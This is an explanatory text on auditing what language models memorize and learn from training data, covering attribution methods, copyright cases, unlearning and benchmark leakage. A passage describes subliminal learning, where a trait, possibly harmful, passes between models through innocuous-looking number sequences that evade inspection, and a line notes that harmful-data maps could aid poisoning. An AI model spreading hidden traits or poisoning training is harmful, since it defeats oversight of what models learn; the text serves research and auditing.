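Influence reveals little about whether a model has stored a text's wording or an abstraction from it, so an auditor needs other evidence. The simplest test is to reword the prompt. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes success on familiar wording and failure on altered versions as a sign that a model relies on memorized patterns. For example, a model that can continue a licence only from its exact opening has probably stored the wording.

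But rewording a prompt can also affect answers that don't depend on verbatim recall. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a test's instructions, but not its questions, using phrases that were either more or less common in the pretraining data. They report only one rewritten prompt of each kind per test. The largest Pythia model answered 28.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the more common phrases and 23.2% with the less common ones. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered 36.4% and 29.8% correctly. A drop in accuracy after rewording is therefore weak evidence of verbatim recall unless it is much larger than the drop for ordinary facts.

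### Kinds of memorized text

Prashanth and colleagues call it recitation when a model reproduces a passage with at least six copies in its training data, reconstruction when the passage follows a regular pattern, and recollection otherwise. They chose six because a model's loss best distinguished memorized from unmemorized passages at that number of copies. The classes therefore depend mainly on the training data and not on how the model produces the text.

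Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the classes match differences in the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages into the classes using these weights, and scored the networks by their F1 on the class they recognised worst. F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and a perfect score is 100.

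The networks scored 64.7 with four classes: unmemorized text and the three kinds of memorized passage. They scored 89.0 with three classes: unmemorized text, memorized passages that the model could largely guess from the prefix, and all other memorized passages. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but the three-class score was still higher after an adjustment for chance.

Passages in the recollection class did not have a distinct attention pattern. Dentan and colleagues suspect that most of them had near-copies in the data or followed patterns that the original rules missed. They also found no meaningful difference between passages with few copies and passages with hundreds. This fits the view that form and number of sources are separate, since the model seems to recite in much the same way regardless of the number of copies. The evidence is limited because the networks were deliberately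 given little training and received only a summary of each layer's attention, so they may have missed a difference.

The layers where influence is concentrated don't cleanly separate recall from abstraction either. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was strongest in the upper layers for memorized quotations and in the middle layers for mathematics and translation. But for simple facts, which can have thousands of sources, influence was also mostly in the upper layers.

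### Loss curvature

Influence functions use the curvature of the loss to correct their estimates, and this curvature may itself carry information about memorization. If a model has memorized one text exactly, a small change to its weights in certain directions sharply raises the loss on that text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that these sensitive directions differ from text to text. When the loss is averaged over many texts, it looks nearly flat along these directions but remains curved along directions that many texts use.

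They used this to edit an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In three of its layers, they removed the weight components with the lowest average curvature. Before the edit, the model could recite almost all of a set of memorized passages. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. Other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
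|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without one | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit's effect on factual recall fell between its effects on reasoning and recitation, and accuracy dropped more for rarer facts. Accuracy hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reasoned correctly until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

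This is good evidence that recitation depends on more specialised weights than logical reasoning does, but it is less useful for classifying an output. The edit damaged arithmetic, which need not involve recitation, and Merullo and colleagues say that precise calculation may simply need delicate weights. The edit also suppressed famous quotations, which probably appeared many times in the training data, so low curvature does not mean that a text had a single source.

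*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds a similar limit in image generators, measuring the curvature of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights. As a model starts to memorize, curvature at training images diverges from curvature at unseen images, but the curvature at a single image does not reflect how many copies of it were in the training data.

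### Models built to show their sources

Some developers have changed the model itself so that it is easier to trace. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, trained models called PRISM to build each prediction from a small set of prototypes. A prototype is a learned list of numbers, and training keeps it close to the model's internal representations of real text. The scores for the next token are

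$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_{i \in \text{active}} a_i\, W p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is how strongly the current text activates it, and $W$ converts internal representations into token scores. The residual $r$ is whatever the prototypes leave unexplained. One PRISM model with 1.6 billion parameters used at most 32 of its 16,384 prototypes for each token. On average, it did as well on standard tests as an ordinary model with the same training data, though another of the same size was 2.4 percentage points worse.

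The formula shows exactly how much each prototype contributed to a prediction, and removing a prototype changes the output accordingly, so in that sense the trace from output to prototype is causal. The link from a prototype to training texts is weaker. The texts that most strongly activate a prototype resemble it, but other texts may have determined its position during training. One prototype could also represent either a thousand sentences about Warsaw or a thousand copies of one licence.

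Ley and colleagues therefore also calculate influence scores using only the prototypes, holding the rest of the model fixed. This was 470 times faster than EK-FAC when sparse records of the training texts were stored in advance. The rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, which they treat as a reference and "not as ground truth". Agreement between two estimates cannot show what would happen if someone retrained the model without a text. The scores also leave out any influence a text had by changing the layers that produce the internal representations.

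In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, which they built at Guide Labs, where some of the PRISM researchers also work. Steerling passes its predictions through a layer of concepts, many of which have labels that people can understand. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output, which tests the concept's causal effect. Madsen and colleagues say that the model can also trace an output to training data, and that one use of this is to retrieve "similar training data" to diagnose an output. However, finding that a training text is similar to an output doesn't test whether the text influenced it.

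### Placing an output in one of the four cases

An auditor could classify an output by testing its form and its sources separately. To test form, the auditor first checks whether the model reproduces a passage more readily than matched unseen text. If it does not, the auditor asks reworded questions about the content and compares the answers with those for similar content that the model never trained on. If the model does no better than the comparison in either test, it could have produced the output without training on the content, so there is nothing to attribute.

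These comparisons need their own controls, because no fixed cut-off works in every case. Ghosh and colleagues applied one loss threshold to models trained on two artificial languages, and it counted almost every string in the first language as memorized and none in the second. Measures that adjusted for each string's predictability showed that the model had memorized nearly all the strings in the second language.

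For the sources, influence scores and word searches can supply a list of candidate texts. The auditor then has to find out what happens without them, first by removing the top text alone and then by removing its near-copies too. The four cases should give different results:

| Output | Wording reproduced more readily than controls | Lost without the top text | Lost without the text and its near-copies |
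|---|---|---|---|
| Locker notice, recited | yes | yes | yes |
| Software licence, recited | yes | no | yes |
| Gist of one article | no | yes | yes |
| Grammar | no | no | no |

A fifth possible pattern is "no", "no" and "yes", which would occur if a thousand websites copied an article and the model kept only its gist. Because the copies all come from one original, the content would depend on them as a group in a way that grammar does not.

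One answer can also combine verbatim recall with abstracted knowledge, so the auditor should test its parts separately. For example, a model might recite a licence's warranty clause and then correctly explain what a warranty is. The wording of the clause would come from copies of the licence, and the explanation could come from thousands of other texts.

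## What an audit of a model's training can establish

An audit of a model's training tests a claim about what the model learned from particular data. A songwriter may claim that a model contains her lyrics, a club member may ask a company to prove that it has deleted his record, and a developer may want to know which data made a model's answers toxic. A score for every training sentence would settle few of these claims and would be irrelevant to some.

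Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about training data and set out the evidence that would answer each one:

| Question | Evidence needed | What this evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would help in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Reading the data and comparing rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern the reader noticed |
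| Does the explanation predict new cases? | Predictions checked against fresh evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data work? | A comparison that isolates the change and includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How did the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose in future |

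Auditors, like developers who choose training data, can confuse what explains a model's behavior with what would change it. Suppose an auditor reads the training sentences with the highest attribution scores for a model's rude answers and finds that most come from sports forums. The forums may explain the rudeness, but someone would still have to test whether the model is politer without them. A developer can also remove data and get a better model without learning why the removal helped.

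### Protected texts and copyright rulings

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, so the songwriter's claim is about verbatim recall. Her auditor needs to show that the model reproduces the lyrics more readily than comparable lyrics it never trained on, which the calibrated test for memorization measures. The auditor doesn't need sentence-level attribution, because the claim doesn't depend on which of the many websites that print the lyrics the model learned them from.

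Courts disagree about whether a model that can reproduce a text is a copy of it. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by the German music-rights society GEMA, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, GEMA showed that simple prompts repeatedly produced the lyrics exactly or almost exactly, and the court inferred from these outputs that the model had memorized the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were often close to 100%.

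A probability of 99% per token on a song lyric is strong evidence that a model memorized it. At that rate, the model would have a 13% chance of producing a 200-token lyric in full in one attempt, and a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 21 attempts. An auditor would still want controls, because a model can predict a repeated chorus without having memorized it.

In the same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to because, as Mondaq points out, the courts had very different evidence about how easily prompts could reproduce the originals, and German and British law define reproduction differently. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*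 describes.

The Munich court went further in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a music generator, which Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* at the end of July. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which also store a work with some loss of detail. Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited Suno from copying six compositions for training in the United States, from holding memorized copies in the model in Germany, and from offering the model or its outputs to the public. The court applied American law to the training and rejected the fair use defence, which judges in California had accepted for two language model developers in 2025. Suno can appeal the ruling.

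*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a comment on this line of reasoning, argues that a model's ability to reproduce a work does not show that it stores the work in any relevant sense. It cites Morris and colleagues' estimate that models can memorize 3.6 bits per parameter, which would limit a billion-parameter model to about 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. However, at 2,000 characters per song, 450 megabytes would hold the lyrics of 225,000 songs even without compression. The limit shows that a model cannot have memorized everything, but it does not help determine whether the model memorized a particular song. The comment also calls for systematic and statistically robust evidence, which is much harder to dispute.

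When Lemley and Cooper reviewed the law in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending, but American courts had not decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorized. Judges had rejected only the broader claim that a model is a derivative of everything it trained on. An appeals court has since ruled against a legal research company, but the judges took care to say it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

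Lemley and Cooper think courts applying current law will most likely treat a model as containing a copy only if people can easily extract the work, though they find this result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, and Cooper led the work on matched comparisons.) The number of attempts needed to extract a work would then matter legally. Most of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* would not appear within 100,000 attempts, so a court might not count it as copied.

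European law also gives developers a reason to prevent verbatim recall in particular. It allows copying for text and data mining, and Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the Munich judgment as extending this permission to training, provided the model does not memorize the works. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a preventive technique that leaves random tokens out of the training loss, so that the model never learns to predict a passage in full. But if different tokens are left out of different copies of a lyric, the model could learn each missing token from another copy. Liu and colleagues found that models could complete passages after training only on altered versions of them.

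### The cause of a single output

Attribution was designed for claims that one document caused an output. The auditor has to state which behaviour the document supposedly changed and what would have replaced the document in the training data. Sentence-level scores can suggest which document to remove, but only retraining without it, or a well-tested substitute for retraining, can confirm that it caused the output.

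A match in OLMoTrace does not establish that the document caused the output either, even if it is the only match. If the club had assigned the code 1234 to a locker, a search would find the notice, but the model might well have guessed that code without training on it.

The auditor also has to rule out a source outside the model's weights. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complained that the Gemini chatbot reproduced its news articles. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it answers, and Szpunar (2026), advising the EU's Court of Justice in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, assumed that it had retrieved the publisher's. If so, an answer that repeats an article word for word may have nothing to do with training. To test the weights, an auditor needs to run the model without its search tool or ask questions for which the tool returns nothing relevant.

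Matlin and colleagues ask researchers to report the sign, size and order of attribution scores separately. Suppose a method gives three documents scores of 3, 2 and 1, and their effects measured by retraining are 1, 0 and −1. The rank correlation is perfect, even though the second document made no difference and the third made the output less likely.

### Deleting a record

People in the European Union can legally require companies to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Deleting a record from the training data does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer can retrain without the record, which is expensive, or use machine unlearning, which edits the finished model to remove what it learned from particular texts.

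Retraining a model without a record removes the record's information only if no other document supplies it. The auditor should therefore test whether the model can still give the information, not just whether it can reproduce the record, for example by asking for the locker code in several wordings. Influence scores can help find the remaining copies, but they cannot show that none are left, since a text the model has learned very well can have a score close to zero.

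Unlearning is harder to verify. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which models recovered suppressed knowledge after further training on other, independent facts. If the new facts did not contain the missing knowledge, it must still have been in the weights. They also cite work in which unlearning damaged knowledge of related subjects. An auditor who sees the edited model refuse one question therefore has little evidence that the target knowledge is gone or that related knowledge is intact.

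After unlearning, a model should behave as if it had never trained on the record. If the record contains a random four-digit code, the model should give that code a probability of about 0.0001. Suppose the code is 4071, and unlearning lowers its probability to one in a billion while other codes stay near 0.0001. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities for all ten thousand codes can then identify 4071 by its unusually low value.

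### Leaked test questions

Developers report their models' scores on public tests, and the questions often end up in training data. An auditor who finds the questions there has shown that the model was exposed to them, but exposure doesn't necessarily raise the score. In *Hubble*, it lowered the score on reformatted puzzles.

To claim that leaked questions inflated a score, an auditor needs to know what the model would have scored without training on them. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which 200 were in the training data. The model answers 90% of these 200 and 70% of the rest correctly, for a total of 74%. The leak added four points if the model would otherwise have answered 70% of the leaked questions correctly too. But the leaked questions may be easier, since well-known questions are more likely to appear on websites. If a model retrained without the 200 questions and their near-copies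 still answers 84% of them correctly, and does as well as before on the rest, the leak added only 1.2 points.

An auditor who cannot retrain the model could write new versions of all 1,000 questions, changing the names and numbers but keeping the difficulty. Accuracy may fall a little across the whole test, because models are sensitive to wording. If it falls from 90% to 80% on the leaked questions and from 70% to 67% on the others, the drop on the leaked questions is seven points larger. Because those questions make up a fifth of the test, this suggests that the leak inflated the overall score by about 1.4 points.

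Sentence-level attribution is of limited use here because a leaked question may strongly influence the model's answer to it without changing that answer from wrong to right. Influence scores could still help the auditor find reworded copies that an exact search would miss.

### Data behind an unsafe tendency

A tendency such as toxicity shows up in many outputs and usually has many sources, so a claim about its origin concerns a group of texts. The toxicity experiment in *IF-Guide* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on which group is removed. It used EK-FAC scores from a model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the highest-scoring tenth of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. According to Matlin and colleagues, removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse by a standard measure of text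 prediction and 13% worse at guessing the last word of a passage.

The document scores reflected common words such as "the" that toxic and harmless texts share, isolated tokens with extreme scores in harmless text, and passages that were actually toxic. Coalson and colleagues reduced the effect of common words by subtracting the influence on non-toxic outputs, and the effect of isolated tokens by keeping only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. They chose the tokens with the small model, and penalising these clusters during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models with up to a billion parameters.

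This answers whether changing the data works, at least for that collection of text. All the models trained on the same text, so the explanation might not identify harmful passages in a new collection. A simple classifier that flags toxic words might also do as well with much less computation. The failed deletion is as instructive for an auditor as the success, because the document scores seemed to identify which data contributed, and only the intervention showed how poorly they did so.

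*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, traced a model's abilities to its training data. An auditor could trace an unsafe tendency in the same way. The scores of single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers sorted 5.68 million documents from the training data of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores in each group. The work took about 37,000 hours on H200 processors.

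They then checked the resulting map by unlearning. In one version they made the model unlearn groups with high influence on a test, and in the other they made it unlearn random groups on the same topic. The table gives the median difference in damage over 72 such pairs, where a positive number means that the high-influence groups mattered more:

| Test | Extra damage, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
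|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The map's prediction was clearly correct for one of four tests and wrong for science reasoning. Either the influence scores were wrong there or unlearning was a poor substitute for removing the data. Retraining small models could help determine which. Matlin and colleagues say that the check supports conclusions about regions of the data but does not identify individual documents as causes.

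Even for social reasoning, where the result is clear, the explanation is uncertain. The most supportive group of documents was labelled "Literature" by topic and "Customer Support" by format. These documents averaged 245 words, contained a lot of dialogue, and often used "I" and "you". Perhaps the model learned social reasoning from conversation, and the literary topic had nothing to do with it. Matlin and colleagues could test this by comparing conversations on other topics with literary texts that have no dialogue.

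Reading the training data would not suggest an explanation for some tendencies. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on the remaining sequences. The second model became fond of owls too, and harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model. When they do, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move its weights towards the other's, whatever the outputs are about.

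An auditor who read all of such a dataset would find only numbers. Influence scores might do better because they compare gradients rather than meanings. But each sequence probably has a tiny effect, and the auditor could not confirm that the scores were correct by reading the sequences they picked out. A more promising approach is to train one copy of the model on these numbers and another on numbers written by a model without the trait, then compare the two copies. This requires knowing which model wrote the data, so developers should keep records of where generated text came from.

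Matlin and colleagues warn that someone could use maps of harmful data to poison a model's training or to concentrate dangerous skills.

### Payment for authors

Attribution cannot determine whether an author deserves payment, which is partly a legal question. As Matlin and colleagues put it, showing that data contributed to a model never gives anyone permission to train on contested data. An author whose book made no measurable difference to a model may still have a claim against a company that copied it without permission.

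Conventus Law reports that the court in the Suno case found the company liable for damages and ordered it to disclose the scale of its use. Use is much easier to establish than influence, because a developer's records can show which songs it copied without anyone having to work out how much each one improved the model. If the parties want to pay by influence, they can use sentence-level scores as an input, but someone first has to choose a rule for dividing the credit, along with the units, baseline and measure.

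### Audits from outside

Most of these tests require the training data, the weights or the ability to retrain, and an outsider usually has none of these. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what an outsider can do with access to the training data but not the model. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind counterfactual memorization.) The outsider can train a proxy model meant to resemble the hidden one and use it to calculate influence scores.

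Proxy models worked well if they had the same type of architecture as the target, even if they differed in size. They failed when their architecture was chosen at random, even when the experimenters trained them to imitate the target's answers. This is discouraging for audits of commercial models whose developers keep the architecture secret. Subliminal learning would be especially hard to study with proxies, because a proxy with different initial weights might never pick up the trait being studied.

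Zhang and colleagues also got informative scores from untrained models. Using such models could save a lot of computation, but they have learned nothing from any text, so these scores must partly measure how similarly that kind of network processes two texts. An auditor should therefore check that scores from a trained proxy predict the results of retraining better than scores from an untrained one.

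Without the training data, attribution in the usual sense is impossible, because there are no candidate texts to score. An outsider can still test whether the model trained on a text they already have, but this test is weak for ordinary text that the model saw only once. Extraction tests, which try to get the model to reproduce training text, are more convincing only when they succeed.

In *Like Company v Google*, a publisher claimed that Google had trained Gemini on its articles. In November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court of Justice, in an opinion that does not bind it, not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used those articles. The publisher's complaint about the chatbot's answers was more successful because anyone could observe them.

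Public disclosure helps only a little. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. A summary may show that a developer used a large collection of web pages, but not whether a particular article was in that collection or survived the filtering.

Authors who plan ahead can produce better evidence. Suppose the sports club invents 100 similar sentences, each with a random code, and publishes only one, chosen by lot. The other 99 are ideal controls because only chance decided which sentence went online. If a later model gives the published sentence a higher probability than all the others, the p-value is 0.01. The club should publish the sentence more than once, since a single copy has little effect on the model, and vary a few words each time so that a filter for exact duplicates does not remove the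 copies. The club also needs access to the model's probabilities and must publish the copies before the developer collects the data.
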